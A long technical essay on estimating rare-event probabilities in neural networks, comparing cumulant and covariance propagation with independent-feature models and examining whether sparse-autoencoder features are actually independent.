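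The basic recipe needs two corrections. First, Wu and colleagues calculate variances, and similar quantities in which one neuron appears more than once, from separate one-dimensional averages. In the ReLU series above, a correlation of 1/16 makes the first term 0.0156 and the second 0.0003, so keeping only the first gives an error of about 2 per cent. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so the correlation is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true variance is 0.341. This error is equally large at any width. Second, when K is odd, the method also tracks a single number that sums the cumulants of the next order in which the indices come in equal pairs.

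With K = 1, that number is the total variance of the layer. The estimator tracks the mean of each neuron but replaces the covariance matrix with the average variance times the identity matrix. This is the version closest to assuming independent neurons. It takes about as much compute as running the network on two inputs, yet its mean squared error is of order 1/n. Sampling would need on the order of n inputs to match that.

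However, this success is little evidence for choosing neurons over other coordinates. A multiple of the identity matrix is unchanged by any rotation, so the K = 1 estimator treats any other set of perpendicular axes as uncorrelated too. Wu and colleagues point out that the distribution of random Gaussian weights is also unchanged by rotation, so they track quantities that have this symmetry. A random weight matrix has no preferred directions, and the network has no learned features that could provide an alternative basis.

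### How well it works

For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that the mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. A faster version that stores the cumulants in factorised form takes time of order n/ε² to reach a squared error of ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the faster version's advantage grows in proportion to the width n. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU, with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

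At width 256, the factorised methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was generally smaller, though the methods still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers. The error followed the predicted 1/nᴷ in wide networks, but a larger K could make the estimates worse in narrow ones.

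When the researchers removed the two corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider. Without the corrections, the K = 1 version assumes that every neuron's input has variance 1, and the K = 2 version uses only the first term of the series for variances as well as covariances. Wu and colleagues' analysis implies that calculating the covariances between different neurons exactly would barely improve the estimates. The estimates for these networks therefore needed accurate variances for each neuron but only approximate covariances between neurons.

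Depth is a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth.

*Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), an entry in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026, suggests how errors build up in a much deeper network. It reports that covariance propagation at width 256 had about 39 times the squared error of Henry's sampling method at the same budget. A single step that started from the true means and covariances was about 52 times more accurate than the full chain. Replacing the estimated means with the true ones at every layer removed most of the error, but replacing only the covariances increased it, apparently because errors in the means and covariances had partly cancelled. These are one participant's unconfirmed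 figures from an AI-assisted write-up. If they hold up, the Gaussian approximation was fairly good at each layer, but its errors accumulated over many layers.

### Rare events in random networks

Low probability estimation is a harder test. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their 4-hidden-layer networks with a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used K = 3, with about the same compute budget as sampling N = 5,695 inputs.

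The relative error stayed below 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 in a million. Sampling at that budget would usually find no examples. Cumulant propagation still outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Two of the alternatives to cumulant propagation used samples to estimate statistics of the threshold's input. The Gaussian method estimated the mean and variance, then read the probability off a Gaussian curve. The other method also estimated the third cumulant. For probabilities below 1/N, including the third cumulant gave better results than the Gaussian method, and cumulant propagation did better than both. The Gaussian method gave similar results when its mean and variance came from cumulant propagation instead of samples, so most of its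 error came from the missing higher cumulants.

The threshold's input is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer. The third cumulant of that input is a sum over triples of those neurons, including triples of different neurons. The successful estimator therefore accounted for weak dependence between neurons, so its rare-event results are not evidence that a plain product model would do as well.

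### Why random weights help

Wu and colleagues explain their results with the central limit theorem. Each output of a large, unstructured weight matrix combines so many values that it is nearly Gaussian, almost regardless of the input distribution. In terms of features, a random network has no learned patterns across neurons that later weights are arranged to detect.

Such a pattern can be practically invisible in any single pair of neurons. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, each with an independent Gaussian background of mean 0 and variance 1. On 1 per cent of inputs, a feature adds 0.5 to some neurons and subtracts 0.5 from the others, always in the same pattern. The covariance this creates between any two neurons has a magnitude of about 0.0025, while correlations of about 0.06 are normal in a random network of this width.

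A neuron in the next layer adds up the 256 values, each with a weight of 1/16 or −1/16. If the signs of the weights are random, the feature's effects mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.5. If training has matched the signs to the feature's pattern, the effects add up to a shift of 256 × 0.5/16 = 8. The table gives the probability that the sum exceeds 5, taking the shift as +0.5 in the random case.

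| Weights | Truth | Independent neurons | Gaussian with correct covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Signs matched to the feature | 0.010 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The neurons have the same joint distribution in both rows. With random weights, treating them as independent is accurate to about 5 per cent even for an event this rare. With matched weights, the same assumption gives an estimate more than 20,000 times too low, because the tiny covariances of all 32,640 pairs of neurons add up with the same sign. Tracking the full covariance recovers that effect on the variance, but the estimate is still about 170 times too low because the sum has two separate peaks, one near 0 and a small one near 8.

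So whether neurons are "nearly independent" depends partly on how the rest of the network uses them. In this example, rotating the coordinates so that one axis lies along the feature's pattern would make all 256 exactly independent. If the layer stored more sparse features than it has neurons, each along a different line, no rotation could do this, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem.

### Trained networks

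Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation and would not work well throughout training. They expect that an estimator for trained networks will need to separate the structured parts of the weights from the random parts, probably with access to the training history.

They did try their estimates in a small experiment, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 and using covariance propagation to estimate the difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples with similar compute. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once the weights are no longer random, or that the consistent bias of covariance propagation may matter more than sampling errors, which vary from step to step and tend to average out. The experiment does not distinguish between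 these explanations.

Wright and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested covariance propagation on a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The network was trained to recognise handwritten digits. They compared the predicted means and variances of its ten outputs with estimates from 75,000 samples, and repeated the test 200 times. On average, the means agreed to within about 0.1 per cent and the variances to within 1 per cent.

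But this was a fairly easy test. Each trial used a single image with Gaussian noise added, so the inputs never covered the full variety of digits. The features that distinguish a 3 from an 8 would probably have stayed mostly on or mostly off within a trial. The method also kept the full covariance matrix, so its accuracy is better evidence for the Gaussian approximation than for independence between neurons. And the comparison covered only means and variances, which are a poor guide to rare outputs.

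The most direct evidence about dependence comes from *Interpretable Estimation of CNN Deep Feature Density*, in which Chapman and Farvardin (2024) measured the joint distribution of activations in three widely used convolutional networks. They tested trained versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on four sets of images. They call the outputs of a network's filters "features", but ReLU acts on each output separately, so these are neurons rather than learned directions. To separate dependence from the shape of each neuron's own distribution, they replaced every activation with its rank among that neuron's values, a technique called copula analysis.

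Many neurons in the deeper layers were independent over their typical range but strongly dependent when their values were extreme. The tendency of large values to occur together is called upper tail dependence, but Chapman and Farvardin also found cases in which an extreme value of one neuron made an extreme value of another less likely. The distributions of individual neurons were also far from Gaussian. In deep layers, the non-zero activations looked more like exponential or similar distributions, and some had even longer tails.

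Shared sparse features would produce this pattern, as in the three-feature example. Chapman and Farvardin similarly hypothesize that extreme activations correspond to the network's strongest detections of meaningful objects. Tail dependence could also have other causes.

Their method might exaggerate the independence at typical values. ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, and in the deepest layer they examined in VGG-19, only 9 to 31 per cent of activations were non-zero, depending on the image set. To rank the activations, they ordered the zeros at random, which makes the order among the zeros independent of everything else. The random ordering can't explain the dependence at extreme values, which is the more important finding for low probability estimation. The networks were also image classifiers, and language models might behave differently.

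## How would an estimator assume independence among learned features instead?

The estimator would describe each layer's activations as a sum of features and apply the presumption of independence to the features' strengths rather than to the neurons. ARC proposed such a method, "independent linear features", in its 2024 post on tail risk. The method can represent the dependence that superposition creates between neurons. However, the estimator first has to find suitable features, and the usual ways of learning them do not guarantee that their strengths are independent.

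### Independent linear features

The estimator assumes the linear feature model described earlier. For each layer, it specifies m feature vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a distribution Qⱼ for the strength aⱼ of each feature. It draws each strength independently from its distribution and adds up the scaled features to get a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ. Each Qⱼ can have any shape. For example, a feature's strength could be zero on 99 per cent of inputs and spread over a range of values on the rest.

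ARC describes the method as "finding a basis for which the presumption of independence approximately applies". In its example of how such features might be used, a catastrophe detector raises an alarm only when an action is too large in 20 specific directions at once, and for each direction the estimator finds a feature that is active with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. But if some common cause switched on all 20 features for one input in a million, the estimate would be too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴.

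To estimate an output probability, the estimator starts with a model of the inputs, works out how the first layer transforms it, and fits a new set of independent features to the result. It repeats this for each later layer and calculates the probability from the last layer's model. At each step, it looks for the model that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the distribution being modelled, where p is the true probability and q is the model's. SAEs are normally trained on sampled activations, one layer at a time, whereas this estimator calculates each layer's features from those of the previous layer, without samples.

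### One nonlinear direction at a time

Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, worked out the details for layers of the form

f(x) = Ax + wψ(⟨Ax, u⟩)

The layer first applies the matrix A to its input x. It then measures Ax along one direction u, applies a nonlinear function ψ to that number, and adds the result along a direction w.

For example, let x = (a₁, a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Let A copy these two numbers into the first two of three coordinates, with u = (1, 1, 0), w = (0, 0, 1) and ψ(s) = ReLU(s − 1). The output is (a₁, a₂, ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)). Its third coordinate is 1 only when both features are on.

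Such layers can be chained to make any MLP. A layer applies ReLU to a single neuron if u and w both point along that neuron and ψ(s) = ReLU(−s), because s + ReLU(−s) = ReLU(s). An MLP layer of n neurons then takes n steps, one for each neuron.

### The variational bound

Suppose the estimator already has an independent-feature model of x, with a little Gaussian noise added, and needs a similar model P of y = f(x). Minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising the average of −log P(y), because the two differ by an amount that does not depend on P. But P(y) sums the contributions of every combination of feature strengths that could have produced y, and there are far too many combinations to check.

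The standard solution is a variational autoencoder. It has an encoder q(z | y), which gives a probability distribution over the strengths z that might lie behind y. For any encoder,

−log P(y) = KL(q(z | y) ‖ P(z)) − E_q[log P(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ P(z | y))

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves an upper bound on −log P(y). The first remaining term measures how far the inferred strengths depart from the distributions Qⱼ, and the second measures how badly they reconstruct y. Training adjusts the features, their distributions and the encoder to minimise the average of this bound. The bound is exact only if the encoder gives the true distribution of strengths for each y.

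### Why independence makes the calculation possible

The average would normally be estimated from samples. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson calculate it directly by making the encoder simple. For each feature, the encoder uses only t weighted sums of the activations, and it treats the features as independent given y. The calculation then needs the joint distribution of those t sums and ⟨Ax, u⟩, the input to ψ. Before ψ is applied, all of these are weighted sums of independent strengths plus Gaussian noise.

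An estimator can build up the distribution of a sum of independent variables one variable at a time, using an operation called convolution. In the earlier three-feature example, the first neuron receives a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2, and each feature is on with probability 0.01. The table shows the distribution after adding each feature.

| Value | Feature 1 | Features 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
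| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.009801 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000198 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.970300 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.019602 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.000099 |

Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, but the number of rows grows slowly. For a thousand on-or-off features, the estimator needs only a thousand convolutions, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the features were dependent, the estimator could not add them one at a time without also tracking which ones occur together.

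Once the table is complete, the estimator applies ψ to each row. A layer with one nonlinear direction is convenient here because it adds only one axis to the table. If each axis has T/ε bins, where T is the range of values and ε is the width of a bin, the table has (T/ε)ᵗ⁺¹ cells. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of features, neurons and bins, but exponential in t.

The reconstruction error takes the most computation because it multiplies the inferred strengths of every pair of features. Each pair needs a table with up to 2t + 1 axes. The table sizes below assume 100 bins per axis.

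| t | Cells for one feature | Cells for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |

A dictionary of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, so even t = 2 would be impractical at this resolution.

A standard SAE encoder has t = 1 because it computes each strength from one weighted sum. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) considered independent on-or-off features with Gaussian noise. They proved that if a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's, no function of one weighted sum gives the exact probability that the feature is on.

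They illustrate the problem with a wet lawn, which might be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely and so makes the sprinkler less likely. But how much the roof matters depends on how wet the lawn is, and a single sum with fixed weights can't capture this. In superposition, directions almost always overlap, so an encoder that needs little enough computation for the analytic method will usually leave a gap between the bound and the quantity it bounds.

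Increasing t does not remove the gap entirely. Suppose two features point in nearly the same direction and an activation lies between them. Either feature might be on, but probably not both. An encoder that treats the features as independent cannot represent "one or the other", however many sums it uses. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson report that for two on-or-off features at a small angle, their method does not exactly recover the original distribution even when the layer does nothing.

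They give no figures for that check, report no experiment on a neural network, and describe their work as an existence proof. ARC says in its post that, in its experiments, the broader approach had not beaten importance sampling, which draws more often from the inputs likely to cause the rare event and corrects for the bias.

### What the usual SAE loss assumes

An estimator might avoid this cost by taking features from an existing SAE. There is some theoretical encouragement for this, because the usual SAE loss is closely related to the variational loss. For an activation vector x of n numbers, let eⱼ ≥ 0 be the strengths that the SAE's encoder computes and x̂ the resulting reconstruction. The standard loss with an L1 penalty is

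L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ eⱼ

Now consider a variational autoencoder with M features and three assumptions:

- The encoder gives the single set of strengths e instead of a spread of possibilities.
- The activation vector equals the reconstruction plus independent Gaussian noise of variance ρ in each coordinate.
- The strengths are independent, and each has an exponential distribution with density μ exp(−μz).

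The negative logarithm of the second assumption's density is ‖x − x̂‖²/(2ρ) + (n/2) log(2πρ). For the third, the density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the negative logarithm is μ Σⱼ eⱼ − M log μ. Adding the two and multiplying by 2ρ gives

‖x − x̂‖² + 2ρμ Σⱼ eⱼ + constant

This is the SAE loss with λ = 2ρμ, up to a constant. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson state the result as a lemma. They call ρ a standard deviation and μ a mean, but the algebra works only if ρ is a variance and μ is a rate. They add that other penalties also correspond to priors, and that the strengths are independent under the prior exactly when the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature.

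The KL divergence between a single point and a continuous distribution is infinite, so the lemma's derivation drops the infinite part by convention. Minimising what remains finds the most probable strengths, but it does not give a true bound on the probability of x. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret the SAE loss in the same way, building on Olshausen and Field's 1997 work on sparse coding. They point out a second independence assumption. The loss also sums over the positions in a text, so its prior treats the strengths at each position as independent of those at every other position.

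So training an SAE with an L1 penalty amounts to assuming that strengths are independent and exponential, but the trained SAE's strengths need not be either. Similarly, fitting a line by least squares amounts to assuming Gaussian errors, though the actual errors can have any distribution. SAEs also treat positions as independent, yet Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance of a language model's activations.

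The exponential shape is wrong for sparse features because an exponential variable is almost never exactly zero. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a related prior. SAE strengths are often zero because minimising the loss gives the most probable value. With one feature of length 1, minimising (x − z)² + λz gives z = x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative.

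Suppose a feature is zero on 99 per cent of inputs and has an exponentially distributed strength with mean 1 on the rest. Its strength exceeds 1 with probability 0.0037. Under an exponential distribution with the same overall mean, 0.01, that probability would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An estimator that uses SAE features should therefore fit each Qⱼ separately instead of using the prior implied by the loss. A spike-and-slab distribution, which puts some probability on exactly zero and spreads out the rest, would be a more natural choice. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes autoencoders with priors of this kind.

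A penalty also doesn't determine a unique prior. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows that the solution to a penalised least-squares problem can be both the most probable strength under the obvious prior and the average strength under a different one.

### Many decompositions of one activation

The L1 loss can even be lower for a dictionary with dependent strengths than for one with independent strengths. In the earlier example of the plane with directions east, north and north-east, suppose the activations come from two independent features, east and north, each on with probability 0.1 and with strength 1 when on. Two dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

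The first contains only east and north. Its strengths are independent, and their average total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The second also contains north-east, and its encoder uses that direction whenever both original features are on. East and north are then each on alone with probability 0.09, while north-east is on with probability 0.01 and strength √2. The average total is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × 1.41 = 0.194, so the L1 penalty is lower. A standard SAE encoder can compute these strengths as ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and √2 ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the east and north coordinates.

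In the second dictionary, no two features are ever on together. The table shows what happens if an estimator still treats them as independent, using the correct distribution for each.

| Event | Truth | East and north | East, north and north-east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation is (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| East coordinate is 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |

The activations are the same in both cases, but only the second dictionary gives an impossible event a positive probability. We therefore can't judge whether a dictionary suits an estimator by how well it reconstructs activations or how sparse its strengths are.

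The variational loss with freely fitted distributions would favour the right dictionary here. If the data and the model include the same small amount of Gaussian noise, the east–north model matches the distribution exactly. Because the directions are perpendicular, the encoder can be exact too, and no model can then have a lower loss. This is an advantage of the analytic method over features taken from an ordinary SAE, though overlapping directions would loosen the bound and weaken that advantage.

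The distribution of all activations may determine a single set of directions even when each activation has many decompositions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives exact conditions for this when the sources are independent and outnumber the measurements. These results don't show which directions to choose if no set of independent features fits the data.

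In practice, the dictionary an SAE learns varies between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the strengths often vary between runs even where the directions seem stable. Estimators built on different runs could therefore give different answers, and the loss would not show which is better.

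Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect. In a synthetic test, different runs found the same small subspace but divided it into different features. An estimator could keep such a subspace together and assume independence only between subspaces, much as the billiard-ball estimator kept each ball's position and velocity together. But the unstable features were mostly rare ones, and they could still have a large effect on rare outputs despite their small effect on average performance.

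### Refitting at every layer

Even a perfect set of features for one layer would not solve the problem for the next. A linear stage keeps the features independent because it changes their directions but not their strengths: A(Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ) = Σⱼ aⱼ(Avⱼ). But the activation function acts on neurons, each of which may contain several features, and its output generally cannot be written as a sum of independent features in any directions.

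The earlier layer that outputs (a₁, a₂, ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)) shows why. Its four possible outputs are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If two independent features in different directions each take two values, their sum takes four values, the corners of a parallelogram, which all lie in a plane. The layer's four outputs do not lie in a plane, so no pair of independent features can produce them. More features would produce more than four points, and features along a single line would produce only points on that line. An independent-feature model that was exact before the ReLU can therefore only be approximate after it.

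The estimator has to choose new features and accept some error. If it uses the three coordinate axes, it estimates the probability of (1, 1, 1) as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is 100 times lower than the true value of 0.01. A better choice is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), with probabilities 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. These features give 0.0083 for (1, 1, 1), which is close to the true value, but also 0.0080 for (1, 1, 0), which never occurs. Covariance propagation has a similar problem when it replaces the output of an activation function with a Gaussian.

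The analytic method makes the problem worse because it handles one nonlinear direction at a time. A layer of 512 neurons requires 512 rounds of fitting, and Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson expect the accumulated error to be unacceptable in practice. Their bounds do not limit this error, because each round checks the new model against the previous model rather than the network. If one round wrongly gives some region of activation space almost no probability, later rounds give almost no weight to errors there. ARC regards layer-by-layer modelling as fundamentally flawed for related reasons, and suggests that an estimator may need to model all the layers together.

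### Features that matter only in the tail

An SAE trained on samples cannot learn a feature that never appears in them. Calculating the loss analytically solves this problem, because the exact average includes every input that the model of the inputs allows. But a rare feature contributes very little to that average, so a model could have an almost perfect loss and still lack ARC's "lethality" feature.

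Suppose that along some direction the activations are usually Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but for one input in a billion a feature adds 10. Leaving this feature out of the model increases the KL divergence by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Modelling a common feature as active on 11 per cent of inputs when the true figure is 10 per cent increases it by about 5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 20,000 times as much. An optimiser with limited capacity would therefore fix the common feature first. But the probability of exceeding 8 along that direction is about one in a billion, and a model without the rare feature gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, more than a million times too low.

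Ordinary SAEs have the same bias. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that the average loss splits into one term per feature, multiplied by the probability that the feature is active, if features occupy perpendicular subspaces and each SAE direction responds to only one feature. A feature that is a million times rarer therefore gets the same share of the dictionary only if representing it reduces the loss a million times more on the inputs where it appears.

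Rarity also slows learning. Vafaii and colleagues show that the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. They rescale the updates to compensate, and in a synthetic test with 16,384 known features, their method detected the rarest quarter better than the SAEs they compared it with. Rescaling helps an SAE learn rare features that its training data contains, but the objective still gives little weight to a feature that almost never appears.

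ARC would like to replace the KL divergence with a loss that weights each error by its effect on the probability of catastrophe, but it has not found a precise definition. This is hard partly because the importance of an early-layer feature depends on how later layers use it, and the estimator fits the early layers first.

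## Are learned features actually independent?

Learned features are not entirely independent. A dictionary of features can account for the dependence between neurons that share an input feature. But the available measurements on language models suggest that features also occur together, imply one another or exclude one another. Most of these measurements concern pairs of features, and they poorly predict how often twenty features are active at once.

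### Sparse, interpretable and independent

A feature is sparse if it is off on most inputs, and interpretable if people can tell what it represents. A single feature can have either property, but independence is a property of a set of features. Features are independent if the strengths of some carry no information about the strengths of the others. A feature for dogs and a feature for greyhounds might both be sparse and interpretable, but they are not independent, because every greyhound is a dog.

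SAE training rewards sparsity but does not guarantee independence, even though the usual loss assumes it. Some features are not sparse either. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features that are active more than 10 per cent of the time in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

Researchers often judge a trained dictionary by how interpretable each of its features is on its own. In *MetaSAEs*, for instance, Levinson (2026) gave a language model a description of each feature and asked it to tell a real example of the feature firing from an altered one. Two features that always fired together could both pass this test.

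Features don't have to be interpretable for an estimator to use them. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network might store an internal loop counter as a direction, even though the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. Such a feature could be very hard to interpret and still be independent of the other features.

### Co-activation above chance

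Levinson also measured how often pairs of features fire together, using the phi coefficient:

φ = [P(i and j) − P(i)P(j)] / √(P(i)(1 − P(i)) P(j)(1 − P(j)))

φ is 0 if features i and j fire independently and 1 if they always fire together. The SAE had 20,480 features and read the residual stream at layer 20 of GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019. Over 35 million tokens, the average absolute value of φ across about 209 million feature pairs was 0.00227.

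This average is small, but larger than sampling noise alone would produce. If all the features were independent and every token were a separate observation, noise would give an average of about 0.00013. Neighbouring tokens are related, which increases the noise, but even counting each 128-token passage as a single observation would raise that figure only to about 0.0015.

Weak correlations can also add up. Suppose an output sums all 20,480 strengths, each with the same variance. If every pair had a correlation of +0.00227, the variance of the sum would be about 47 times its value under independence. Positive and negative correlations would largely cancel, but an average that ignores signs doesn't measure how much.

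Levinson then tried to make the features less dependent. A second, smaller SAE learned to reconstruct the first SAE's feature directions, and a penalty discouraged the first SAE from using directions that were easy to reconstruct. At the best setting, the average size of φ fell by 7.5 per cent, while the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. The strongest penalty increased co-activation, so pushing directions apart does not reliably make the features' strengths independent.

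The 7.5 per cent figure may overstate the improvement. Levinson reports that four separately trained ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215, compared with 0.00210 for the penalised SAE and the 0.00227 used as the baseline. If all these figures came from the same procedure, the improvement over a typical ordinary SAE was only about 2 per cent. In a less thorough test on the larger model Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 features at layer 23, the penalty had small and mixed effects on co-activation.

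Some co-activation reflects the structure of language. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that features associated with adjectives also fire strongly with nouns, as expected if they register an adjective's role in modifying a noun. Other co-activation comes from how a dictionary divides up meanings. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which a dictionary could represent with its own feature or with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature firing together. A linear dictionary that uses the pair can't distinguish mentions of the company from cases where the two features fire together by accident.

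The encoder can also create dependence. Suppose two feature directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart. An activation of strength 1 along one direction has a component of 0.5 along the other, so a simple encoder may activate both features. At 120 degrees, as in the earlier triangle, the component is -0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) says that its features must co-occur if the angle between them is acute and cannot co-occur if it is obtuse. This is too strict for SAEs in general, since an encoder that ignored values up to 0.5 would not activate the second feature in the 60-degree example. But the paper acknowledges that many of the features it found were probably redundant to some extent.

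### Hierarchy and absorption

Features that form a hierarchy depend on each other in a more predictable way. Suppose a dog feature is on for 1 per cent of inputs, and a greyhound feature is on for 0.1 per cent, only ever when the dog feature is also on. Suppose also that their directions are perpendicular and that each has strength 1 when on.

As in the example of east, north and north-east, the sparsity penalty favours a dictionary that turns the dog feature off for greyhounds and uses a single diagonal direction to represent both the dog and greyhound components. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. Absorption makes the "dog" feature harder to interpret, since it now misses greyhounds, but it can help an estimator that assumes independence.

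| Event | Truth | Separate features | Dog absorbed into greyhound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and greyhound components both present | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Greyhound component without dog | 0 | 0.00099 | 0 |
| Dog component of strength 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.000009 |

With separate features, every greyhound activates both the greyhound feature and the dog feature, and the product model underestimates how often they fire together by a factor of 100. With absorption, the dog feature doesn't fire when the greyhound feature does. Ignoring this exclusion adds little error here, because two rare features would seldom fire together even if they were independent.

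Language models show signs of similar structure. Levinson recounts an experiment by Bussmann and colleagues (2024), who trained a second SAE on the directions of a first. The second SAE decomposed a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many previously active features, even though the new phrase still has the noun's properties. Absorption could explain this, but so could a change in how the model itself represents the phrase.

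### Splitting and mutual exclusion

A dictionary can also split a feature into several narrower ones. In Levinson's ordinary SAE, one feature fired on the word "too" in phrases like "too hot" and "me too". The penalised SAE had a separate feature for each sense. Since most uses of "too" have only one sense, we might expect the two features to exclude each other.

Levinson's correlations show that learned features often fire together. One feature was split into two more specific ones, and the original had a φ of 0.710 with one and 0.799 with the other. If all three fire rarely, as is likely for features tied to one word, each new feature must fire on at least a fraction φ² of the tokens where the original fires. These fractions are 0.504 and 0.638, which add up to 1.142, so the new features must fire together on at least 14 per cent of those tokens and are not independent.

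Mutual exclusion is harder to detect with φ than co-firing is. If every feature in Levinson's SAE fired at the average rate of about 0.3 per cent, φ would be only −0.0031 for two features that never fired together, compared with 1 for two that always did. An average absolute φ of 0.00227 is therefore compatible with a dictionary in which most pairs never fire together.

The essay on the strong feature hypothesis gives an example of exclusion in which a model represents objects by colour and shape, with three of each. A dictionary could contain six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination such as "red circle". The essay warns that a larger dictionary might memorise the combinations instead of finding the simpler features.

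Neither dictionary has independent features. If all nine combinations are equally likely, a product model for the six features correctly gives "red" and "circle" a joint probability of 1/9, but it also gives 1/9 to an object that is both red and blue. Only about 20 per cent of its probability falls on objects with exactly one colour and one shape. The figure for the nine-feature dictionary is 39 per cent. An estimator could avoid the problem by treating colour as one variable with three values and shape as another, since these two variables are independent.

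Exclusion can also arise when a feature has a continuous range. Suppose an SAE can use at most k features at once. Lubana and colleagues proved that if activations vary locally in k or more dimensions, an accurate SAE must sometimes use different sets of features for nearly identical activations. They link this to feature splitting. Switching between sets makes the features dependent, and this dependence comes as much from the dictionary's limits as from the language model.

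### Correlations change the dictionary

So far we have assumed that an SAE finds the right directions and only their strengths are dependent. Correlations between features can also change the directions the SAE learns. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies an SAE with one feature, trained on activations made from two true features, f₁ and f₂, which have perpendicular directions and are on with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2. When f₁ and f₂ fired independently, the SAE learned f₁ correctly, and its constant term included some of f₂.

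A short calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose the SAE's feature is on exactly when f₁ is on. The constant term that minimises squared error is the average activation when f₁ is off, P(f₂ | not f₁)f₂. The best direction for the SAE's feature is the difference between the average activations with f₁ on and off:

f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)]f₂

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the SAE learns f₁. Now suppose f₂ is on for half of the inputs where f₁ is on and for 10 per cent of the others, which still makes 20 per cent overall. This correlation changes the best direction to f₁ + 0.4f₂, so the SAE learns a direction that corresponds to neither feature.

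Larger dictionaries have room for both features, but correlation can still interfere with training. In experiments on synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that learned features clearly matched the true ones only when feature co-occurrence stayed below a critical threshold. An estimator that takes its features from an SAE therefore relies on weak dependence both for the SAE to find the true features and for the product model to combine them.

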